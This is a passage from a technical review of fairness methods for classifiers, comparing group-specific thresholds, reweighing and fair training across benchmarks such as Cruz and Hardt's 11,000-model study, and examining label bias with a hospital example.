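Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, classifiers have to be made fair during training. Their examples prove that adjustment can fail, but in those examples group membership predicts the outcome better than anything else in the data. That is rare in lending, and a model that uses only one column of data is easy to avoid. How far real scores fall short is an empirical question, which Cruz and Hardt studied experimentally.

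### Building fairness into the training

The alternative that Woodworth and colleagues propose still includes the adjustment, but only as a finishing step:

1. On half of the data, find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose true and false positive rates differ between the groups by less than a small allowance.
2. On the other half, adjust that classifier's decisions to remove most of the remaining gap.

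The allowance is necessary because exact equality on a sample is usually impossible. If the data contain two people with positive labels from one group and three from the other, the true positive rate can be 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second, so the two rates can be equal only at 0 or 1.

The adjustment is useful because a complex model can have nearly equal error rates across groups on the training data but much less equal ones on new people. The more complex the available models, the larger this hidden gap can be. The adjustment chooses only four probabilities, so it can fit little of the random variation in the sample. The amount of data it needs depends on the tolerated gap and on how common the rarest combination of group and outcome is, but not on the model's complexity. Halving the tolerated gap requires about four times as many records.

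The adjustment also adds little error at this stage. If both error rates differ by at most α between the groups, equalising them adds at most α to the overall error, because both groups can be given the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates, which worsens no rate by more than α. In the earlier example with two groups of 1,200 people, the gaps were 20 points and equalised odds added 4.2 points of error. When the prediction depended only on group membership, the gaps were 100 points, so the limit was useless.

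The same reasoning gives a tighter version of Hardt and colleagues' bound when the loss is the share of wrong decisions. With a distance of 0.05, each group can come within 5 percentage points of the ideal rates. Both groups can then have a false positive rate 5 points higher and a true positive rate 5 points lower than ideal, which adds at most 5 points of error instead of 14.

Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is intractable for almost every interesting family of models, and adding a fairness condition does not make it easier. Woodworth and colleagues therefore considered linear models with hinge loss, which can normally be trained quickly. They proved that coming close to the best such model whose decisions satisfy equalised odds takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the result need not be linear and may violate equalised odds slightly. The proof assumes that a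 certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. If it is, no efficient method can guarantee a near-optimal result on all data, though good approximations may still be possible on ordinary data.

They also offer a weaker criterion that is easy to compute, called equalised correlations:

cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group).

Here var is the variance and cov the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The condition allows the score to be correlated with the group only to the extent that the outcome accounts for the correlation. For linear models with squared error, adjusting the finished score is again optimal under this condition and does not require the individual features. But a score can meet the condition and still lead to unequal error rates.

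### The best fair classifier has a threshold for each group

Even when we know that an optimal adjustment exists, we still have to work out its form. For demographic parity, we can start with the most accurate classifier, which predicts "positive" for everyone whose probability of being positive is above one half, and then narrow the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions with as little loss of accuracy as possible. As with Kamiran and Calders' cut-offs, changing the predictions for people whose probabilities are closest to one half loses the least accuracy, and each change narrows the gap more in a smaller group.

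The changes should continue until closing a little more of the gap would cost the same in either group. That happens at these thresholds:

favoured group: ½ + t / (2 × its share of the population),

disadvantaged group: ½ − t / (2 × its share of the population).

The number t is zero if the gap is already acceptable. Otherwise, it is just large enough to make the gap acceptable. The US census data has about twice as many men as women, so the women's threshold should move twice as far. If the men's threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the women's should fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

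These formulas come from *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024), which also derives similar ones for equal opportunity and for equal false positive rates. Earlier papers had found parts of the answer. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) showed that separate thresholds are best when some gap is permitted, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) gave an explicit threshold for exact equal opportunity. Its method learns the probabilities from people with known outcomes and sets the thresholds using people whose outcomes are unknown, who are often easier to find. With enough data of both kinds, the resulting classifier approaches the best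 fair one.

Menon and Williamson also showed that the loss of accuracy depends on how many people's predictions have to change and how far their probabilities lie from the original threshold. Fairness does not reduce accuracy if the features that predict the outcome have little to do with the group.

Zeng and colleagues used simulated data for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy, and showed that this accuracy falls faster as the gap closes. Under equal opportunity, reducing the permitted gap from 30 to 20 points lowered the best possible accuracy from 75.7% to 75.3%. Reducing the gap from 10 points to zero lowered it from 74.5% to 73.1%.

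Later practical work has built on the threshold form. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses it to let a firm change the balance between fairness and accuracy after training by varying t alone. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses it to estimate the best balance any classifier could achieve.

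Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the result to measures of how decisions affect people. For example, a loan may harm someone who later defaults, while a refusal leaves them no worse off. With such measures, the best rule for a group can be an upper threshold, which gives the positive decision to the people with the lowest probabilities. Although such a rule is optimal in theory, few lenders could explain to good borrowers why worse ones got the loans.

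Equalised odds is harder because two rates have to match across groups at once. Zeng and colleagues give a formula with one threshold per group for any permitted gap above zero, but it cannot cover every case. If one group's ROC curve lies well above the other's, using one threshold per group cannot bring both rates close across groups unless almost everybody or almost nobody is accepted. In that case, choosing randomly between two thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues do, works better.

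### Three routes to the same classifier

Once a firm knows the best threshold H for a group, it can apply that threshold to the finished score. Zeng and colleagues prove that changing the data or the training instead leads to the same classifier.

| Stage | What to do in a group with threshold H |
|---|---|
| Before training | Multiply the number of positive records by 1 − H and of negative records by H, then train as usual |
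| During training | Count each false positive as H mistakes and each missed positive as 1 − H |
| After training | Predict "positive" if the estimated probability is above H |

Like reweighing, the sampling multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, here (1 − H)/H. With H = 0.30, the odds of someone with a probability of 0.40 rise from 0.67 to 1.56, so the prediction becomes positive. The costs have the same effect, because predicting "positive" is worthwhile when p × (1 − H) is larger than (1 − p) × H.

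In simulations with 10,000 training records, the three methods had almost identical accuracy. Under strict demographic parity, all three reached 72.2%, compared with a theoretical maximum of 72.7%, and left an average gap of 1.3 points.

So changing the data is not inherently worse than changing the decisions. Kamiran and Calders' weights also multiply each group's odds, but by the wrong amount. Their multiplier depends only on base rates, but the best one also depends on how people's probabilities are spread out, which determines how many predictions change when a threshold moves. Two datasets with the same base rates get the same weights even if one needs a much larger correction. Zeng and colleagues instead try a value of t, train a classifier, measure its gap and revise t until the gap is as small as they want.

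Kamiran and Calders wanted demographic parity, but reweighing falls far short of it in Woodworth and colleagues' population. The reweighed classifier there is the best one for equalised odds, but it accepts 86% of Group A and 14% of Group B. This 72-point gap is not much smaller than the 90-point gap in the labels.

The weights can also divide the correction badly between the groups. In the US census data, they imply thresholds of about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men. The women's threshold is 0.22 below one half and the men's is 0.08 above it. The ratio of these distances is about 2.7, but for demographic parity it should be 2.0. Another pair of thresholds would therefore be more accurate while leaving the same gap between the groups, though probably not by much.

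Under equal opportunity, base rates are again only part of the problem. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) considers a single feature that follows a bell curve among the positive and among the negative people of each group. The most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity at every relative cost of mistakes only if three things are the same in both groups:

- the odds of a positive label
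- the distance between the averages of positive and negative people, relative to the spread among positive people
- the ratio of the spread among positive people to the spread among negative people

Reweighing equalises the odds of a positive label across groups, but it cannot make a feature more informative. If a test separates good and bad borrowers less clearly in one group, no weight based on group and label will make the separation clearer.

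The search for t takes several rounds of training, or repeated changes during a single round. A firm willing to measure the gap and retrain can start from Kamiran and Calders' simpler weights and improve on them.

### When the classifier cannot use the group

The best classifiers described so far use each person's group to make predictions, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid and the law may restrict. If the group is available only for training, the best rule for demographic parity instead uses the probability that someone with the person's features belongs to the favoured group. Menon and Williamson showed that each person then gets their own threshold, which rises with this probability.

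Suppose a classifier that knows a person's sex would use a threshold of 0.60 for men and 0.30 for women. With the same t, a classifier that cannot see sex uses 0.30 for features found only among women and 0.60 for features found only among men. Between these extremes, the threshold rises linearly with the probability that the person is a man. A woman whose record looks 90% likely to be a man's would face a threshold of 0.57, almost twice the 0.30 she would face if the classifier knew her sex. A man whose record looks typical of a woman's would benefit from a lower threshold.

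Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that a classifier that has to guess each person's group is never more accurate than separate thresholds that accept the same share of each group. Once those shares are fixed, the most accurate choice is to accept the people with the highest probabilities in each group. A classifier that guesses the group will usually pass over some of them for people with lower probabilities. This confirms that Kamiran and Calders were right to treat group-specific cut-offs as a "top-line".

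To show who is affected, Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired people purely on work experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. They then trained a classifier under a constraint that hiring rates be nearly equal, without letting it use sex to make predictions. It met the constraint by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

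Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had been admitted at almost equal rates, so they created a bias by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to "rejected". The other columns, such as country and research interests, gave only weak clues to gender. Even so, the constrained classifier, which was meant to help women, rejected 43 applicants who would have been admitted without it, including five women.

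*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a rule favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who applies to work on machine learning is then at a disadvantage because her choice of field is unusual for a woman.

The loss of accuracy in the admissions study was small. Before any correction, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The constrained classifier raised this ratio to 77.6%, and separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy. The constrained classifier could not raise it any further, but separate thresholds brought it close to 100% while losing less than one more point of accuracy.

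The contrast was sharper on US census data. With the constrained classifier, women's rate of positive predictions was 29% of men's, slightly below the 31% with an ordinary classifier. Separate thresholds raised it to 52.9% at the same accuracy. But Lipton and colleagues tested only one constrained method, which relies on an approximation, so these figures probably overstate the disadvantage of not using group membership.

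Sometimes a classifier loses nothing by ignoring the group. In Woodworth and colleagues' population, the best classifier for equalised odds uses only the feature. At the other extreme, when the features reveal the group completely, a flexible model can apply separate thresholds without having the group as an input. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a training method that arrived at group-specific thresholds in this way. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly. Individuals are most at risk between these extremes, where the features reveal enough about the group to influence decisions but not enough to identify each person's group correctly.

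## How do the methods compare when tested on data?

Many researchers have assumed that the equalised-odds adjustment loses more accuracy than necessary. The method is very simple, and Woodworth and colleagues showed that it can fail badly on specially constructed data. According to Cruz and Hardt, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on it. The assumption is still common. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that in-processing methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves post-processing aside for the same reason.

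Cruz and Hardt tested the assumption on 11,000 models and found the opposite, at least for data in tables. Adjusting the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative they tried. They think earlier studies reached other conclusions partly because those studies did not compare the methods on equal terms.

### Two faults in earlier comparisons

One fault in some comparisons is to require exact equality from the adjustment but allow most other methods a small gap. In the earlier example with a yes-or-no classifier, suppose a new method has an error of 28.5% and a gap of 5 percentage points. It looks better than the adjustment with exact equality, which has an error of 29.2%, but the adjustment's error is 28.1% when it is allowed the same 5-point gap.

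The other fault is comparing methods built on models of unequal quality. A team might build its new method on gradient boosting and compare it with an adjusted logistic regression. If gradient boosting predicts the outcome better, the new method can score better even if its way of achieving fairness is worse.

Cruz and Hardt solve the problem of strictness with the relaxed linear program described earlier, which adjusts a model to any chosen gap. Unequal models are harder to deal with, because a fair training method produces only a fair model, with no ordinary version to compare it with. They therefore use "unprocessing", which keeps the fair model's scores and chooses the thresholds for each group that give the highest accuracy, however large the gap becomes.

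In the earlier example with scores, the firm misclassified 25% of people in each group under equalised odds. Unprocessing its classifier means moving Group A back to its middle threshold, where the error is 20%, and leaving Group B at 25%. The overall error is then 22.5%, which is the figure to compare with an ordinary model's error. One can also adjust the same scores again to match another model's gap.

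Unprocessing cannot restore information that the scores have lost. If a fair model is still inaccurate afterwards, its scores are poor. If it becomes as accurate as an ordinary model, the fairness constraint had mainly moved its thresholds. Ordinary models hardly change when unprocessed, because their scores are usually close to calibrated in every group. When scores are calibrated, people with the same score have the same chance of the positive outcome whatever their group, so the most accurate threshold is the same for all groups.

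### The experiment on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They also combined these with five fairness methods.

| Fairness method | What it does | Combined with |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | Recodes people's features to hide their group | All four algorithms |
| Correlation remover | Removes correlations between the features and the group | All four |
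| Exponentiated gradient | Trains repeatedly while adjusting the penalty for unfairness, then combines the models | All four |
| Grid search | Tries a range of penalties and keeps the best result | All except the neural network |
| FairGBM | Adds a fairness constraint to gradient boosting | Gradient boosting only |

With the four ordinary algorithms, this makes 20 combinations. They trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per task.

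The five main tasks used data from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey. In each task, the models predicted one of income, health insurance coverage, commuting time, change of address or employment for between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. The protected attribute was race, with four groups. Cruz and Hardt repeated all five tasks with only the two largest groups, white and Black people. The eleventh task used 49,075 records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) to predict who would use a lot of medical care.

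For each census task, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess every model on another 20% and pick the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Adjust this one model to every permitted gap, from zero up to its own unconstrained gap, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the adjusted versions with all 1,000 original models on the last 20%.

The gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. In all eleven tasks, the adjusted versions of the chosen model formed a Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs in which accuracy cannot rise without widening the gap. At every gap size, they were at least as accurate as the other models, within the margin of error.

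Among the alternatives, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best. Both pre-processing methods did poorly, and learned fair representations achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy. On the income task, unprocessing the models from exponentiated gradient and FairGBM gave them about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models, so the training constraint had done little that changing the thresholds could not do. This agrees with Wilms and Heitz's result that the best trade-offs come from group-specific thresholds, whatever the stage of intervention.

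The adjustment is also much faster. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, whereas exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as training an ordinary model. Models trained under a constraint also varied widely in how well they met it, so a firm that wanted a gap of 5 points might have to train many models to find one that achieved it.

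*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) estimates the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness that any classifier could achieve on a given dataset, then measures how far existing methods fall short of it. The leading methods came close to this limit on three standard fairness datasets and a survey of US high-school students. If these estimates are right, elaborate new methods have little room for improvement on such data.

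### How far the result reaches

In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model used a fairness method. It was gradient boosting with the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and gradient boosting with grid search for changes of address. So a firm still has reason to try fairness methods, since one of them may produce the best scores to adjust.

It is less clear that these methods won because of their fairness constraints. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have given some of them an advantage. Chance probably helped too. The comparison included six kinds of gradient-boosting model, each with 50 random settings. If all six were equally good, the ordinary kind would come first only one time in six.

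The experiment did not include reweighing, so the poor results of the two pre-processing methods are not direct evidence against it. But for a flexible model that uses the group as an input, reweighing amounts to setting one particular threshold for each group, so there is little reason to expect it to beat thresholds chosen specifically to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt measured only gaps in error rates, so their experiment does not show how the methods compare on demographic parity, which is reweighing's own target.

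Some of the eleven tasks also had little unfairness to correct, which makes it hard to tell the methods apart. When the data included only white and Black people, the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points in four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point in two. On MEPS, by far the smallest dataset, the margins of error were the widest, and Cruz and Hardt think the scores may have been further from perfect. Because the adjustment depends on accurate scores, small datasets are a good place to look for exceptions.

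Hardt helped develop the original method and co-wrote this test of it, so independent confirmation would be useful, though the two authors published their code and the results for every model. No other team seems to have repeated the full experiment. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested whether it helps to combine fair training with a later adjustment. Its models trained under a fairness constraint until the gap fell below a set level, and post-processing then reduced the gap further. The combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but its results were usually between theirs. This is the expected result if fair training mostly has the same effect as adjusting the thresholds.

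### Benchmarks that include reweighing

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compares reweighing with three other pre-processing methods: learned fair representations; the disparate impact remover, which edits features so that their distributions are similar in all groups; and optimised pre-processing, which makes small random changes to both features and labels. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of positive labels, in percentage points, after each method changed the data.

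| | US census (Adult) | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Reweighing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned fair representations | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Disparate impact remover | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Reweighing looks best on this measure because the formula for its weights guarantees a gap of zero on any dataset. The disparate impact remover appears to have no effect only because it changes features, and this measure counts labels. Learned fair representations closed the gap by giving nearly everyone the same label. In the COMPAS data, the number of positive labels fell from 2,795 to 161 out of 5,278, and in the German data the method labelled all 1,000 people good credit risks.

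A better test is to train a classifier on the changed data and see how it behaves. Oldfield and colleagues report such a test of reweighing, using logistic regression on the US census data at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Across most of this range, the gap in positive predictions was closer to zero with the weights than without them. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of truly negative people who are predicted negative, was about as high as without the weights. The gaps in error rates still fluctuated with the threshold. This is encouraging for demographic parity, but it comes from one algorithm on one dataset.

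*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared reweighing with the equalised-odds adjustment in an unusual setting, where models learned from synthetic records that imitate real ones. The records were generated under differential privacy, which guarantees that no single person's record can change the output much. This guarantee requires random noise, which makes predictions less accurate and can widen the gaps between groups. The study used four datasets, three learning algorithms, eight fairness methods and twelve levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The models were tested on real records, except for one dataset that was artificial from the start.

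Reweighing was the most consistent of the three pre-processing methods. It reduced the gap in positive predictions and lowered accuracy moderately, but it reduced gaps in error rates much less. The equalised-odds adjustment gave better trade-offs overall, as did reject-option classification, a later method by Kamiran and colleagues that revises uncertain predictions by group.

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined accuracy and the gap into a distance from perfection:

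distance = √(½ × (1 − accuracy)² + ½ × gap²).

They also used a version that replaced accuracy with another measure of predictive performance, and took the gap in either true positive rates or positive predictions. In each of 11,088 comparisons, they took the better of two post-processing methods, the equalised-odds adjustment and reject-option classification, and compared it with the best method from another stage. Post-processing did better in 72.8% of the comparisons with pre-processing and 79.2% of those with in-processing. On average, its distance was smaller by 0.020 and 0.029 respectively. For scale, a classifier with 80% accuracy and a gap of 10 points has a distance of 0.158, and closing the gap without losing accuracy would reduce it to 0.141. Both average advantages are larger than that reduction, so they matter in practice.

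These win rates compare whole stages, so they do not show how often the equalised-odds adjustment alone beat reweighing alone. They also depend on weighting accuracy and the gap equally, and they do not show whether a method narrowed a gap by missing more cases in one group, as reweighing did in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation.

Noise in the training data may also favour post-processing, which in this study used real records to set its corrections. To check this, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used privacy-protected records for that step too, and the two leading methods stayed ahead. Compared with training on the synthetic data alone, the fairness methods on average reduced the gap in true positive rates by 11.9 points and the gap in positive predictions by 8.8 points, but increased the difference in overall accuracy between groups by 2.0 points.

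### Why rankings change from one study to the next

Benchmarks of many methods rarely find a single best one. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018), an influential early benchmark, tested four fairness methods on five datasets, with ten random splits of each dataset into training and test records. It did not include reweighing or the equalised-odds adjustment. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the rest on every dataset, and a single method's results varied greatly from split to split.

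*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks, using many measures of performance and fairness. The best method outperformed the others in only 30% of the scenarios.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) covered far more datasets in *Bias Begins with Data*, combining 44 with different protected attributes to form 136 scenarios. They trained 5,440 models, using either no fairness method or one of seven. The seven included Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds but not reweighing. Many of the methods changed accuracy or fairness by no more than one percentage point. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing (which trains a model alongside a second one that predicts people's group from the first one's output) tended to rank well, but their positions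 varied considerably.

Learned fair representations ranked well in Simson and colleagues' study but lost a lot of accuracy in Cruz and Hardt's, and the two studies measured different things. Simson and colleagues ranked methods without first bringing them to the same gap, so a method that gives up accuracy to reach a very small gap can still rank high on fairness. They also used logistic regression for the pre- and post-processing methods, while adversarial debiasing trains its own model. Both faults that Cruz and Hardt describe may therefore affect the ranking. Simson and colleagues present their results as an illustration of how much datasets matter and do not claim to have settled which method is best.

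Researchers looked for scenarios in which the methods' gains and losses followed different patterns, and found a set of 22 in which each new scenario was, on average, negatively correlated with those already chosen. This is strong evidence that success on one of these datasets is no guide to success on the others. For every method, one of the most important characteristics of a dataset was how well the other columns could predict the protected attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

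#### Weak datasets

Much of the research relies on three datasets with known defects: the 1994 census data, whose peculiarities Ding and colleagues described, COMPAS and German Credit. Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided the last two. Earlier investigations had found measurement biases in the COMPAS data, and leakage, meaning that some columns give away the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The German data cover only 1,000 people, date from 1973 to 1975 and have coding errors that make it impossible to determine a person's sex accurately. Friedler and colleagues, like many others, had nevertheless derived sex from these records and used it to test methods.

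Another of Friedler and colleagues' datasets covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. The label records whether each firefighter's combined score reached 70, so there is almost nothing to predict. A method's rank on such a dataset is weak evidence of how it would perform in a bank.

#### Small groups and random splits

How the data are split matters because the gap between groups is often measured on few people. Suppose a test set has 50 truly positive people in each of two groups, and the classifier finds about half of them. The difference in true positive rates then has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If two methods differ by 3 points on one such split, the result could easily reverse on the next. Friedler and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results over several random splits. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, also warns that small differences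 in data preparation can change results significantly.

The problem is worse when researchers measure the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) sought demographic parity by applying group-specific thresholds from Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The gap shrank in only 12. Two simple checks reversed six of the nine failures. The table shows four of these six, with gaps in percentage points.

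| Data and model | Gap before and after | Check | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | Leave out tiny groups | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | Leave out tiny groups | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| School grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | Set thresholds on new records | 23.5 → 0.7 |
| Medical care (MEPS), random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | Set thresholds on new records | 8.6 → 3.7 |

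The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one has a positive prediction rate of either 0% or 100%, so that one person can determine the gap between groups. Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed eight of the 1,235 people. This makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't test whether the classifier treats people in those groups fairly.

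The random forests failed for a different reason. They had almost memorised their training records, so their scores on those records looked nearly perfect. Thresholds chosen on the same records did not suit new people, whose scores were much less clear-cut. Choosing the thresholds on records the model had not seen solved the problem, and Cruz and Hardt's procedure does this.

In the three remaining failures, the gap was below 2 points before the adjustment and grew by at most 2.2 points. Narla suggests checking whether a model has a substantial gap before trying to correct it. This seems sensible, but four near-fair cases provide little evidence for any particular cut-off.

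#### The choice of measure

A method can do well on one measure and poorly on another. In Narla's study, setting thresholds for demographic parity reduced a logistic regression's gap in positive predictions by 81% on the medical data, but setting them for equalised odds reduced its gap in error rates by only 12%. For gradient boosting on school grades, the reductions were 9% and 64% respectively.

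Friedler and colleagues found that fairness measures mostly fall into two families. Measures based on error rates tend to rise and fall together, as do measures based on rates of positive predictions. A study's choice of family therefore matters much more than its choice of measure within that family, and can favour either reweighing or the equalised-odds adjustment.

The results also depend on the measure of performance. Narla's models for consumer loans originally predicted default for few borrowers, under 4% with gradient boosting. After the adjustment, the gradient boosting model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the actual rate. The fairness condition may not have caused this increase, because Narla had also set the program to maximise balanced accuracy, while the original model used the ordinary threshold of one half. Separating the two effects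 would require also adjusting the original model to maximise balanced accuracy without a fairness condition.

*ABCFair* (2024) lists further obstacles to comparing methods. Methods differ in whether they can handle several protected attributes at once or only one, and in whether they produce scores or decisions. Most benchmarks also measure accuracy against labels that the researchers suspect are biased. *ABCFair* therefore includes a dataset with two sets of labels for the same people, so that a method can be trained on one set and tested on the other.

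### Images, text and language models

There is much less evidence for data that isn't tabular. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they attribute their result partly to gradient boosting, which probably produces nearly perfect scores on tabular data. It is not known whether a large network's scores on photographs are good enough for the same result to hold. The adjustment also requires each person's group, which is seldom recorded with a photograph or a comment.

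Image studies often leave out group-specific thresholds or replace them with something weaker. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares its own training method with five others on medical scans, including chest X-rays. Three of the five give some training images more weight or rebalance the training data, but none sets thresholds by group, even though the paper's stated aim is equalised odds.

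*Fair-FLIP* (2025), a study of detecting faked photographs of people, includes a method called threshold-based post-processing. This method searches for the single threshold for all groups that gives the fairest result. That threshold can easily be very high or very low, which sacrifices accuracy for fairness. The results are therefore not evidence against Hardt and colleagues' method.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* has a better design for such comparisons. It tests in-processing methods against a post-processing method by Zeng and colleagues, using two collections of face photographs as well as the census and COMPAS tables. It scores each method on its whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in positive predictions, which avoids comparing methods at different levels of strictness. However, its fairness criterion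 is demographic parity, so it does not test equalised odds.

Post-processing suits commercial language models because customers usually cannot retrain them. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) presents one such method, which estimates how likely each combination of group and label is for a given input, then learns a simple rule that turns these estimates into fairer decisions. Because the method estimates the group, it does not need a record of every person's group at decision time.

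The tests cover three of the usual tables (the census data, a newer census income dataset and COMPAS), short biographies from which the model predicts a person's occupation, and online comments. Each test measures the method's accuracy at 15 limits on the permitted gap, from almost zero to the gap without any correction. For the biographies, the method equalises only true positive rates, because full equalised odds across many occupations would take much more computation. Because the criteria differ between the tables and the texts, results on one are not a direct guide to results on the other.

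## What if the labels or the group records are wrong?

Equalised odds depends on accurate records of outcomes, whereas Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing partly for labels they distrusted. Yet reweighing doesn't change any labels. If a company rejected a qualified woman out of prejudice, her record still counts as a rejection, but with a smaller weight. Whether the smaller weight is enough depends on how the errors got into the records.

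### Missed cases of an illness

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to decide who should be treated for an illness that is equally common in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 500 people have an abnormal blood test, and 450 of them are ill. Of the 500 with a normal test, 50 are ill. The best rule is to treat only the people with an abnormal test.

Doctors examine members of Group B less often and miss half of the group's cases, regardless of the blood test result. The records list the people with missed cases as healthy.

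| Blood test | Group A: recorded ill | Group A: recorded healthy | Group B: recorded ill | Group B: recorded healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 450 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| Normal | 50 | 450 | 25 | 475 |

An ordinary classifier that can see the group picks the more common label in each cell. It gets Group A right but treats nobody in Group B. According to the records, it makes fewer mistakes than the best rule (350 against 400), but it actually makes more (600 against 200).

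This is label bias, a systematic error in one group's recorded outcomes. The numbers are invented, but Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, cite evidence that the quality of medical evaluations differs significantly between racial groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments that changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Changing the labels harmed fairness considerably more than removing group members from the data, and the group's true positive rate fell in every dataset.

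### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that requiring equal opportunity on the faulty records can let training recover the best rule. Treating everyone with an abnormal test reaches 450 of the 500 recorded cases in Group A and 225 of the 250 in Group B, or 90% in both. Doctors missed cases regardless of the test result, so the cases they recorded are a fair sample of all cases. Under equal opportunity, if the hospital treated nobody in Group B, it would also have to treat nobody in Group A, which would add far too many mistakes.

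Equalised odds doesn't work here. Among people recorded as healthy, the best rule treats 10% of Group A (50 of 500) but 37% of Group B (275 of 750). Most of those 275 people are ill, but because they are recorded as healthy, the rule seems to treat too many healthy people in Group B.

Blum and Stangl's theorem also covers data from which some members of Group B are missing altogether. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

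(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

Here r is Group B's share of the population, η is the chance that the best rule is wrong about a person, and ν is the share of Group B's positive people whose label became negative. The quantities β₊ and β₋ are the shares of Group B's truly positive and truly negative people who appear in the data. If the first condition fails, rejecting everybody produces fewer recorded mistakes than the best rule, and if the second fails, accepting everybody does.

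In the hospital example, r is 0.5, η is 0.1 and nobody is missing from the data, so the constraint works as long as doctors miss fewer than 89% of Group B's cases. If Group B made up a quarter of the population, the constraint would work unless doctors missed every case in the group.

Blum and Stangl also considered weighting Group B's positive records so that the group's ratio of positives to negatives matches Group A's. In this example, each of those records would count three times. Kamiran and Calders' weights instead move both groups to the overall recorded positive rate, here 37.5%, which is too low because it counts the missed cases as negatives.

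| Approach | Finds the best rule if doctors miss less than this share of Group B's cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44% |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights | 70% |
| Equal-opportunity constraint | 89% |
| Blum and Stangl's weights | 100% |

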